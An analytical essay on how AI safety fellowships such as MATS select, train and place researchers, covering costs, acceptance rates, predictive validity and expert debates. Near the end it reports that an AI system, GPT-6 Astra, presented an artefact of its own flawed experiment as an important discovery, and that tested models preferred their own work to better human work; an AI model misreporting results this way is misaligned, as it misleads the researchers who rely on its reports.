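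Other programmes turn away people they would have liked to take. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) calls these people "near misses" and notes that a few organisations send them a separate letter. Zurek suggests inviting them straight to the interview stage of a similar programme. This could get some good applicants into a fellowship without creating new places, since two fellowships may look for different things.

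Zurek also finds that the field has plenty of junior researchers but few senior ones to supervise them. MATS, however, has had more prospective mentors than places for fellows. For winter 2024–25, it expected to take 80 fellows, but 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223. It accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. MATS could therefore have expanded, but only with mentors its selection committee had ranked lower. The careers of German doctoral students in the 1930s suggest that the added places would have been less valuable than the existing ones.

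The shortage may be worse after the fellowship, when an employer has to supervise a new researcher for years rather than weeks. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd, one of the leaders of MATS, reports that applications from fellows were growing by a factor of 1.8 a year and applications from mentors by 2.2, but the number of researchers in post by only 1.25. At those rates, applications from fellows would rise almost sixfold in three years, while the number of working researchers would roughly double. More fellowship places would do little to close that gap unless organisations also created more supervised jobs.

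### What a place at MATS costs

According to Kidd's figures, MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first open round, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 2025 rate is about 7% counting only people who completed every stage. According to the programme's analysis *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, it had 2,203 applicants in summer 2026 and made 126 offers, a rate of 5.7%, so the long fall in the acceptance rate may have ended.

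MATS put another 63 people on a waiting list that summer. At least one mentor had thought well enough of each to rank them, so MATS could have grown by half and still admitted only people its mentors had ranked.

Applicants also put in many hours, which is part of the reason wider advertising is cheap for a programme. yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, describes spending 22 hours on an unsuccessful application to MATS, including four on the general form and 13 on applications to particular mentors. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* records 31 hours. If everyone who applied in summer 2026 spent four hours on the form, and the 804 who reached the mentors' stage spent another 13, the total was about 19,000 hours, or 150 for each offer.

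For its ten-week fellowship in autumn 2026, MATS offered a stipend of $5,000 a month and a computing budget of $8,000 a month, or about $30,000 per fellow before housing, meals, travel, staff and mentors' time. By a rough estimate using the earlier method for ranked applicants, the last person admitted to one of 126 places from 2,203 applicants has a 2.6% chance of being in the most able 1% of applicants if validity is 0.3, and a 4.2% chance if it is 0.6. Finding one more such person would cost about $1.1 million at the lower validity and $0.7 million at the higher, in stipends and computing alone. Funders might consider that worthwhile for someone who opens up a new line of research, but not if that person would have entered the field anyway.

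In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published cost-effectiveness models of several student and professional programmes. It estimated how many extra years of research, adjusted for quality, each programme produced for its cost. Costs and the job market have changed since then, so the estimates are out of date, but the same reasoning still applies. For MATS, the cost of each additional researcher depends heavily on how many fellows would have worked in AI safety without the programme, which nobody has measured. If 80% of fellows work in AI safety afterwards and 60% would have done so anyway, the programme adds one researcher for every five fellows, at a cost of $150,000. If only 30% would have done so anyway, it adds one for every two fellows, at $60,000.

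### Placements and new organisations

MATS says that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security and about 10% have co-founded an organisation or research team. Alumni have co-founded more than 30 of these, including Apollo Research. By August 2026, MATS had supported over 630 researchers, who had co-written more than 215 papers.

Other fellowships may do about as well. Clay, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, collected the profiles of 647 participants and alumni from nine programmes, including MATS, and estimated that about 80% of alumni were still in the field. Clay calls the estimate rough. It covers only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who left the field may well be less likely to do so. It also relies on quick judgements, made partly with AI tools, about which jobs count as AI safety.

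None of these figures has a comparison group. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* finds that nobody has taken up Clay's public request to study how many fellows would have entered the field anyway, and that some programmes give different placement figures on different pages. The closest evidence is a 2023 survey in which MATS asked its scholars what they might have done otherwise, allowing more than one answer. Half said they might have done independent research, 46% said they might have studied on their own and 41% said they might have worked at a technology company. Many would evidently have stayed close to the field, though perhaps with less success.

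In the third quarter of 2025, MATS received 123 replies to a survey asking alumni how the programme had helped them. Respondents mentioned better research or technical skills 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. Skills help a fellow do better work in any job, but a stronger CV or a reference may only help the fellow get a job ahead of somebody else, so the field can gain much less than the fellow does. Mathematics may likewise have gained less than the individuals hired when Soviet mathematicians competed with Americans for a fixed number of posts.

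The count of new organisations also needs to be read with care, because Kidd says he did little more than give a short talk in each programme and invite interested fellows to speak to him. He expects most of the founders already wanted to start an organisation. New organisations also differ greatly in value. When Kidd listed seven that another incubator had helped to launch, Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, was excited about two, quite negative about one and neutral or unsure about the rest.

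### Alumni who work on capabilities

Some graduates of AI safety training programmes go on to make AI systems more powerful. Kidd estimates that about 2% of MATS alumni work on capabilities at leading AI companies. In an earlier MATS survey, three alumni chose "working/interning on AI capabilities" as their occupation. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, though one also worked on alignment. Clay estimates 4.5% across all nine fellowships, but this counts everyone at a leading company who was not explicitly on a safety team, so some of them may do neither safety nor capabilities research.

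A commenter on Kidd's post gives an example of how such careers can begin. Between 2018 and 2020, the commenter helped run workshops to interest people in AI safety. The participant they saw change most clearly arrived uninterested, left wanting to work on safety, and took a capabilities job at OpenAI a few months later. The commenter still thinks the workshops did more good than harm.

Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, argued that most fellows would have worked in machine learning anyway. He also guessed that one additional typical MATS researcher in safety was worth five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers. Even without that guess, having 2% of alumni in capabilities isn't very alarming. With 80% in safety, each person in capabilities would have to do 40 times as much harm as a safety researcher does good to cancel out the benefit.

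About 22% of MATS alumni do safety work at for-profit companies, which include the leading AI developers, and the impact of this larger group is harder to judge. Habryka thinks that safety researchers at these developers have come under pressure to understate the risks, and that sending more talent there has set the field back. Kidd thinks their work is valuable and wants more of it. If this 22% did as much harm as the others do good, MATS's net benefit would fall by more than half. Any estimate of that benefit therefore depends far more on how one values safety work inside companies than on the few alumni who openly work on capabilities.

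### SPAR, BlueDot Impact and ARENA

SPAR accepts almost as small a share of its applicants as MATS. It plans to take a little over 500 of 6,000 applicants in 2026, or about 8% or 9%. The programmes differ more in who applies and what applicants need to have done already. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* suggests, from anecdotes, that the typical person admitted to a full-time paid fellowship has already been first author of a paper at a leading machine-learning conference, or done something equivalent. Such fellowships select partly on research record, while SPAR gives people a first project with which to build one.

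SPAR could grow quickly because it is remote, allows part-time work and pays no stipend. In late 2025 Kidd put its latest intake at about 300, three times that of MATS. He would bet that the average SPAR participant has significantly less impact than the average MATS participant. But SPAR also admits people at an earlier stage, so the comparison doesn't show how good its selection or training is.

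BlueDot's online courses reach many more people than MATS. Nearly 1,000 of the 7,000 people it has taught (about 14%) now work full time in AI safety, compared with 80% of MATS alumni. If the programmes were entirely responsible for those jobs, BlueDot would place more people per dollar than MATS as long as it spent less than about $5,400 per student, which an online course very probably does. But many of its students took the course because they already planned to enter the field, and some later went through MATS, so both programmes count them.

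ARENA is harder to assess because Clay's data don't cover its alumni directly, but the data do show how people move between programmes. Among 218 people from MATS, Clay found 13 links with SPAR, nine with AI Safety Camp and seven with ARENA. Only 15% of the MATS group listed an earlier fellowship. The true share must be higher, because people often leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles, but MATS still seems to find many of its fellows outside the usual sequence of courses.

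Kidd argues that early-stage programmes can safely admit many people because ARENA, MATS and funders can apply strict standards later. A commenter replied that this later filtering takes up skilled people's time. The commenter also said that beginners learn from one another, so a weaker first-stage group may produce fewer strong candidates for the next stage. This second objection applies more to local groups and shared projects than to self-paced courses, where a weak participant hardly affects anyone else.

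### Whether MATS fellows have got better or worse

Kidd wrote in late 2025 that the bar at MATS had risen with every programme for four years. He cited the falling acceptance rate and said that mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on the CodeSignal coding test had consistently increased. Habryka answered that the median participant had obviously become worse over the last few cohorts. He wrote that participants were perhaps better at machine learning, but that half of them could not really explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence, and they lost interest when he talked about strategy.

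Kidd thinks the estimate of "half" is wrong, but he agrees that the average fellow spends much more time on experiments and less on strategy documents than three years earlier, and considers this good. More of MATS's mentors now run empirical projects and want people who can carry them out. Habryka doubts that strong technical skills are what the field most needs.

Both descriptions could be accurate if programmes select for what is easy to measure. Suppose coding skill and understanding of the risks are unrelated among applicants. A programme that admits a third of them and weighs the two equally gets fellows who are, on average, 0.78 standard deviations above the average applicant on each. If it later admits only 4.3% but gives coding four times as much weight, its fellows will average 2.1 standard deviations above the average applicant on coding but only 0.52 on understanding, which is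 lower than before despite the stricter selection. With equal weights, both figures would have risen to 1.5.

After its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS planned to screen more applicants for software engineering. For the empirical track in summer 2026, it weighted its main score 50% on research skills, 35% on technical skills and 15% on soft skills. An earlier screen for whether applicants' thinking fitted the programme's aims turned away fewer than 10% of them.

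Habryka also thinks growth makes selection worse. Once a field has money and prestige to offer, more people learn to look like good candidates, and every test becomes less informative. On this view, a falling acceptance rate is a warning, because it shows how many people are competing for the same reward. Kidd replied that he had felt little pressure from rejected applicants to lower standards. That doesn't fully answer Habryka, because applicants can prepare for a test without pressing anyone to lower standards.

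Another commenter suggested that the first cohorts drew on people who had been interested in AI safety for years, most of whom have now taken part. Later cohorts would then contain fewer such people even if admissions had never changed.

MATS's own records provide a partial check. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* (MATS, 2026) gives mentors' ratings out of ten for four cohorts, and *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives the number of applications.

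| Cohort | Completed applications | Fellows rated | Average rating | Middle half of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | 95 | 7.20 | 6.38–8.12 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | 76 | 7.34 | 6.50–8.00 |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 106 | 7.16 | 6.56–7.75 |
| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 | 93 | 7.52 | 6.75–8.25 |

The ratings don't show a steady rise or a steady fall. In the three cohorts that had finished when Kidd wrote, they went up slightly and then down, by amounts that chance could easily explain. The increase in the fourth cohort is larger. The ratings are a poor test of Habryka's complaint, though. Mentors score fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation. A mentor who likes a fellow's experiments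 tends to rate the fellow's knowledge of AI safety highly too. The mentors have also changed, and the figures begin in 2024, two years after the early cohorts that Habryka remembers.

One person who attended both the summer 2023 and summer 2025 programmes guessed that quality had fallen slightly, because they met fewer people who greatly impressed them, though also fewer who seemed very incompetent. Similarly, the middle half of the ratings covered a narrower range in summer 2025 than in summer 2024, before widening again. If impact is heavy-tailed, a programme that replaces a few brilliant but erratic people with reliable ones could raise its typical standard and still achieve less.

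### Whether applications predicted performance

MATS (2026) also checked whether its admissions evidence had identified the fellows whom mentors later rated highly. The coding test had not done so in any of three successive cohorts. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that a randomly chosen accepted applicant had a higher coding score than a rejected one 70% to 78% of the time. But among fellows, the correlations between coding scores and mentors' ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02.

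In summer 2025, fellows with higher coding scores tended to be rated lower for knowledge of AI safety and for commitment to the mission, with a correlation of −0.33 for each. Selection could create this pattern, as it could among Nobel nominees, because applicants with poor coding scores had to stand out in some other way, such as commitment, to get in. The correlations therefore don't necessarily mean that the test favours people who care less about the risks. MATS still has good reason to follow its analysts' advice to give the test less weight, because the test takes applicants' time and did not help to predict who would do well.

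Applications as a whole were more informative. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* finds that they accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts. These figures are too high, because a model with several features and only about 60 fellows will fit the data partly by chance. A standard correction, assuming the fewest features the description allows, lowers them to about 2%, 26% and 15%. The last two correspond to correlations of about 0.5 and 0.4, which would be respectable for any hiring method.

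Because of range restriction, applications may have been better predictors among all applicants than among fellows. But many mentors rated people they had chosen themselves, and a good first impression may have influenced the later rating. With errors possible in both directions and so few fellows, a validity anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6 is plausible.

MATS's main score also agrees fairly well with mentors' choices. Mentors hardly ever ranked the lowest-scoring applicants they saw, but the score was much less useful for ordering the rest. The analysts conclude that MATS can probably identify the people least likely to succeed, but that fine distinctions within the top fifth are largely guesswork. Reviewers of grants and inventions had similar trouble telling the strongest candidates apart.

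One rule in the scoring multiplies an applicant's research skills score by 0.6 if their experience is in a distant field, so an outstanding physicist could score below a fairly good machine-learning researcher. This may help predict who will be productive within ten weeks, but it is a poor way to find outsiders like those who brought new ideas to fields in the life sciences after a leading scientist died.

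*Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 people in the summer 2026 round, about a quarter of applicants, had applied before. They did better than first-time applicants, mostly because more of them passed the early stages. They may have improved since they last applied, or the more promising people may have been more willing to reapply.

Applications leave most of the variation unexplained, so a fellowship can learn a lot from watching people work. MATS has been fairly lenient in using this information to decide who continues. In spring 2024 it accepted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied to continue, and in 2025 it extended about three quarters of the whole cohort. The trial programme in the earlier calculation was so effective because it kept only the best 10% to 30%. A new MATS residency, which supports researchers for six to 24 months, could provide that stricter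 second round of selection.

### How unequal the results are

MATS staff wrote in a comment on the summer 2023 programme that its top one to five scholars were plausibly responsible for most of its impact. MATS has not published the figures needed to test this, such as the share of alumni citations held by the top 1% or 10%.

Its totals allow a rough estimate of how unequally citations are distributed among papers, though not among people. At one point alumni had written about 160 papers with 7,800 citations in total, and 40 of the papers had at least 40 citations each. If citations per paper follow a log-normal distribution, these figures imply a σ of about 1.6, so the top 10% of papers would have a little over 60% of the citations. Citations are distributed less unequally among physicists' papers, for which σ is about 1.1. Part of the difference must come from the ages of the alumni papers,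 since some were several years old and others were new.

Papers are also unevenly spread among fellows. *Do application features predict post-program publications?* shows that 16 of the 42 people whose last programme was the summer 2024 fellowship had no recorded publication, compared with two of the 33 who went on to its extension. The extension gave people more time and support, but it also selected those with promising projects. Applications predicted moderately well who would publish at all, and in recent cohorts an applicant's earlier publications were the most useful predictor. This doesn't show that anyone could have predicted which fellows would write the most important papers.

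A programme could test whether its highest-scoring applicants go on to do the best work. It would record every applicant's scores and, as suggested earlier, use a lottery to choose among those near the cut-off. Five years later, experienced researchers would judge every applicant's work without knowing who had been a fellow.

A lottery could show relatively quickly whether a place makes people more likely to work in AI safety. Suppose 60% of winners were working in the field after a few years, compared with 40% of losers. A study would need about 100 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference. Four rounds, each with 60 applicants for 30 places, would be enough, and MATS now runs three a year. Effects on exceptional careers would be much harder to detect. If a place doubled someone's chance of such a career from 2.5% to 5%, researchers would need about 900 people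 in each group, which is more than MATS has ever trained. Several programmes would have to share their data, and the answer would still take years.

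## What surveys and experienced researchers say about whom to recruit

A controlled study of fellowships would take years, so people who run and fund programmes rely mostly on career histories and expert opinion. Career histories suggest that programmes have brought some valuable people into AI safety who might otherwise have done something else. Experienced researchers disagree about how selective programmes should be and whether newcomers can learn enough before AI does most of the research.

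### What people in the field say influenced them

In its 2023 survey, Coefficient Giving asked the 329 respondents to name the four things that had most influenced their careers, without giving them a list. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving's field-building team was funding.

| Influence | Respondents who named it |
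|---|---|
| University group | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Writing by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher | 11% |
| MATS | 2% |

Writing was a common influence among survey respondents. Six authors, including Yudkowsky, received 101 mentions in total, compared with 82 for university groups, although one respondent could name several authors. This supports advertising widely more than adding places. The low figure for MATS means little, because the survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS had barely started.

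Respondents knew that Coefficient Giving was asking, which may have brought its grantees to mind. A bigger problem is that the survey covered only people who had entered the field or seemed likely to, so it can't show what share of the students reached by university groups were influenced. If the groups reached 1,000 students to produce those 82 mentions, they influenced one in 12, but if they reached 20,000, they influenced one in 244. The percentages also give every respondent equal weight, so if the top 1% of respondents (three people) account for much of the impact, their answers hardly affect the results.

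Bergal also asked people whose work she thinks is important how they came to do it. Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, considered AI safety "kind of weird and vague" as a student at Cambridge and expected to go into finance. Friends in the university's effective altruism group got him thinking about other careers. On a call, 80,000 Hours convinced him that he could try safety research without being sure about it, and put him in touch with people who did it. He nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street but spent a year on three safety internships instead. None was a great success as research. He first found work that suited him in his next job, at Anthropic, where Chris Olah introduced him to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models.

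A programme that judged Nanda on his first internship might have let him go. But he was also a Cambridge student with a good chance of a job at Jane Street, so a selective programme would probably have noticed him. His case supports approaching able people who are undecided and letting them try several things, though it gives little reason to lower admission standards.

Somebody gave Marius Hobbhahn *Superintelligence*, a book on the risks of advanced AI, in his first week of university in 2015, and he later studied machine learning to prepare for safety work. A count of people who entered the field because of MATS would therefore exclude him. Yet Hobbhahn says that "Apollo definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", because MATS gave him time to develop a research plan and find his first colleagues.

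These two cases show that programmes can matter to successful people, but not how often they do. Bergal left out anyone who followed the same path and achieved little, and she couldn't include people who would have done well if a programme had accepted them. The people she asked can only guess what they would have done without the programmes.

### Richard Ngo's case for seeking only the best

Ngo used to think luck explained why the first people to worry about AI predicted its progress better than academics did, and why entrepreneurs such as Elon Musk succeeded repeatedly. He now believes that people can be skilled enough to keep succeeding, and has concluded that it makes little sense to recruit many people and hope for good results. He thinks the field mainly lacks excellent thinking, which people who join only after hearing a softened message or seeing others join can seldom provide.

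Ngo's conclusion doesn't follow from skill alone, because recruiters also have to recognise skill early, and beginners don't have a long run of successes to show. His change of mind is therefore a better reason to back people with strong records than to admit fewer beginners.

Ngo also thinks that the best thinkers in AI safety are still disproportionately people who joined before about 2015, and wonders whether later arrivals could have founded the field. He admits that his picture rests on fuzzy intuitions and gossip, and suggests an alternative explanation, that founders seem brilliant because everyone still works within the ideas they introduced. One of the four newcomers he says he respects is Hobbhahn, who came through a personal grant and MATS, so a programme that admits dozens of people at a time can evidently find someone who meets even Ngo's standard.

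One commenter who replied to Ngo accepts that a few people produce most of the progress but argues for explaining the problem widely anyway. Finding the best people takes a lot of effort and is error-prone, so some excellent ones will never hear a good explanation if recruiters approach only those they have already identified. Spreading ideas takes much less effort. The commenter had hosted about 60 people at retreats in 2022 and 2023 and thought that only two had a good grasp of the central ideas in alignment. That figure could support recruiting narrowly, because it suggests that very few people are suitable, or recruiting broadly, because it suggests that a recruiter has to meet about 30 people to find one. But it reflects only what the guests understood at the time, and some of the others may have learned those ideas later.

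Another commenter doubts that early members stood out for their judgement. About a dozen people who attended the commenter's college between 2017 and 2020 now work full time in AI safety, far more than from other colleges at the same university. The colleges probably admit similar students, so the most likely explanation is that friends persuaded one another. If joining early depended on having the right friends, many equally able people never had the chance. Ngo says he needed a lot of encouragement before he got involved, and was then lucky to meet world-class people.

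Some readers agreed with Ngo. One wrote that none of the later arrivals they most respected had needed outreach, and thought that publishing good essays had helped more than most attempts to build a movement. Nanda's history shows that some people do need outreach. But Ngo's critics don't want to water down the message either, so the two sides agree more about advertising than they seem to. An honest, demanding essay can reach a million people without obliging anyone to admit them.

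Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, sees MATS and Redwood as two approaches to getting more safety research done. He told Bergal that it was very unclear which had worked better, but that MATS was at least competitive. He added that any rule of thumb that would have kept people from working on MATS in its early days had turned out badly.

### John Wentworth's technical bar and Ryan Kidd's answer

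Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, thinks most researchers work on easy problems instead of the most important ones. He considers this the field's main failure and blames it on recruitment.

He explains this with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on a hard problem, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob picks an easier problem, produces something tangible and gets more funding. Funders can see that Bob has made progress but can't easily tell whether it matters, so over time the field fills with people like Bob. If this is right, short trials may select the wrong people, however well mentors judge the results.

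Wentworth's solution is to recruit people who can make progress on the hard problems, which he thinks takes roughly the ability and knowledge of someone with a physics PhD. He doesn't require the degree itself, and has only an undergraduate degree. He argues that student groups have mostly brought in ordinary science and engineering students, and that no training programme can replace years of technical study.

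Kidd replied that this doesn't describe MATS, where only about 20% of fellows in the previous four programmes had been undergraduates. About half of those accepted were working professionals. Personal recommendations brought in the most applicants, and student groups came sixth, behind sources such as posts on X and online courses. In summer 2024, the average age of fellows was 27. Of 90 fellows, 12 had a doctorate and 11 were working towards one.

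These figures correct Wentworth's account of where recruits come from, but they don't show that the fellows meet his bar. Only about one in eight had finished a doctorate in any subject, and Wentworth thinks a doctorate in machine learning teaches less general technical skill than one in physics. Kidd and Wentworth disagreed about how able the fellows are. Wentworth judged by how clever people seemed in conversation and in talks, and he rated MATS fellows below those at PIBBSS, a smaller programme with more theoretical research. Kidd pointed out that many MATS applicants got full marks on its coding and aptitude tests. But if many people get full marks, the tests can't separate the very able from the exceptional. Some earlier studies of gifted children found no differences at the top for the same reason.

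The two programmes also differ in size. PIBBSS had 12 fellows in its latest group, and Kidd noted that the 12 oldest fellows at MATS had a median age of 35. A large programme can have a lower average than a small one and still contain as many outstanding people. If the field depends on those few people, their number matters more than the average, as long as the others don't take up too much of the mentors' time.

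Kidd also rejected the story of Alice and Bob because he thinks researchers often give up on an approach at the first obstacle, even though nobody has proved it can't work. In his view, Alice may have stopped too early, and Bob's modest results may lead to useful work. One commenter compared Bob's position with the early history of large language models, when many academics dismissed work that later proved central. If experts misjudged which research would matter, a small group of them may also misjudge which newcomers will do important work.

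Others questioned whether the hard problems need a physicist's skills. One commenter thought they called for creativity, careful reasoning and a willingness to stay confused for years, as Einstein did while working towards special relativity. Wentworth answered that he valued physicists mainly for knowing many mathematical tools, most of which people could in principle learn on their own. A ten-week fellowship is a poor test of whether someone can tolerate years of confusion, and may even favour people who can't. Kidd accepted part of this criticism and wanted to fund some fellows for one or two years so they could explore new directions without applying for another grant every six months.

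### Whom organisations want to hire

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. At technical organisations, the scarcest people were senior researchers who could supervise others. Without them, an organisation can't train juniors, so it hires only people who need little guidance. Some larger organisations could have supervised more staff but had internal headcount limits.

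MATS divides the people organisations want into three types. "Iterators" quickly run experiments within an existing line of research, "Connectors" create new lines of research, and "Amplifiers" manage projects and help others do their work. Technical teams mostly want Iterators now, but a majority expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments. Demand for Amplifiers is also growing.

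Teams currently want mainly highly competent researchers rather than rare originators, but job openings probably understate the value of originators to the field. A typical organisation has one founder with a new idea and many employees who develop it, so someone with a different idea is more likely to start an organisation than to fill a vacancy. MATS suggests that training people who can set research agendas may be more valuable than training more people to work on existing ones.

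Managers trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong recommendation from a colleague they knew, more than qualifications, interviews or even publications. Some found three-month projects too short to show whether a fellow could work independently or only did well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people. A programme could give many people a short trial and then give a few of them a much longer one.

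Governance organisations met many technically strong candidates who didn't know how government works. They instead wanted people with experience inside government who could explain technical matters clearly. A bar at the level of a physics doctorate would needlessly exclude many of these people.

The interviews are only a rough guide to demand in late 2025, because MATS chose the organisations, spoke to few people in governance and summarised its impressions. It hadn't formally checked how accurate the predictions in its similar 2024 report were, so its forecast about Connectors could easily be wrong.

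### How AI changes what a recruit is worth

AI agents can now carry out many experiments, which makes it more important to choose the right ones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much researchers differ in this judgement, which it calls research taste. The estimate is part of its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which predicts when AI will automate coding and later surpass the best people at almost everything. The model assumes that a researcher three standard deviations above the median has about 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, and that each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor.

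This corresponds to a log-normal distribution with a σ of 0.44, almost the same as the 0.46 for Q among physicists. The best of 1,000 people would have only about 37% more taste than the best of 100. Answers from 12 people support the log-normal shape, because they imply that each standard deviation raises taste by about the same proportion between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top. Under a power law, the proportion would be larger near the top. Twelve opinions are weak evidence, though, and the agreement with Q may be a coincidence.

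The best researchers may contribute more than the figure of 3.7 suggests, because the model averages taste across a company's staff, while a leading researcher often decides what everybody else works on. AI agents could widen the gap further by letting one person direct many more experiments. If a researcher's results are proportional to taste and to the square root of spending on agents, the best way to divide a fixed budget is to give someone with 3.7 times the median taste about 14 times as much as a median researcher.

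*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that AI researchers already spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. Two days at that rate would cost more than the stipend and computing budget for a ten-week MATS fellowship. A funder who wants more safety research can therefore either add fellows or buy more computing for researchers who have already proved themselves, and the second option doesn't require predicting who will do good research.

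People still have to supply much of the judgement. Udinmwen cites OpenAI figures showing that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test of six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

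*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment that gave the models it was testing too little room to answer. The models returned nothing in 22% of the runs, and GPT-6 Astra reported this as an important discovery about them. A researcher who accepts such a result could waste months, and MATS's interviewees said that junior engineers are more likely than senior ones to accept poor AI output.

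Models are also weaker at originating research than at carrying it out in other tests. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they hadn't seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of that paper's improvement. In political science, Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published work but mostly failed to choose better questions. They also cite a broader analysis in which AI's taste in experiments has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. If this is right, good judgement may not stay scarce for long.

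For now, AI makes it less useful to recruit people who can only carry out instructions, and more useful to recruit people with good judgement. Applications are poor evidence of judgement, but AI may make trials more informative. If a fellow can use agents to finish three small projects in the time that one used to take, mentors would have much better evidence of the fellow's judgement, as long as they can assess the results without waiting years for citations.

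### Whether newcomers can mature in time

One commenter on Bergal's article expects AI to outperform top experts by 2028, and guesses that half of the people who start serious work on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability. The commenter would already put less effort into the earliest stages of recruitment. Junior researchers might also find it harder to learn, because many people develop the judgement needed for senior jobs while working in junior ones, and MATS's interviewees expected less demand for junior technical staff within two to five years.

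Short timelines favour people who can start quickly, even over students who might eventually become better researchers. If human safety researchers remain useful for three more years, a student who needs two years of training would contribute for one year, while an experienced machine-learning researcher who needs three months would contribute for two and three quarters, which is 175% longer. If human researchers remain useful for ten years, the experienced recruit would contribute only about 22% longer than the student.

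Some field-builders reply that training is often faster. One says that many people, including some university students, have done useful work within a year of getting involved. He or she would cut back mainly on programmes for school pupils. Another points out that newcomers can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. The objection also applies less to policy and communication, where much of the work is persuading people and earning their trust.

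In 2023, Kidd argued that shorter timelines made MATS's work more important, while rapid growth would be riskier if there were plenty of time for careful research. In a separate estimate, Kidd supposed that aligning advanced AI would take as much work as the Apollo programme, or 810,000 person-years. If AI made each researcher 30 times as productive and the field had three years, it would need 9,000 researchers, up from a few thousand now.

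Shlegeris thought the estimate combined too many doubtful and inconsistent assumptions to be informative. Another critic objected that some research has to happen in sequence, however many people are available. If an essential series of discoveries takes four years, 9,000 people can't finish it in three. In that case the field would gain more from a few people who could make each discovery sooner.

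Nobody knows which timeline to plan for. When the AI Futures Project revised its model in December 2025, it pushed back its forecast for the full automation of coding by three to five years, which is longer than most newcomers need for training. To be useful whether timelines are short or long, a programme could give more of its places to experienced people who can contribute within months, and keep some for students who learn unusually fast.
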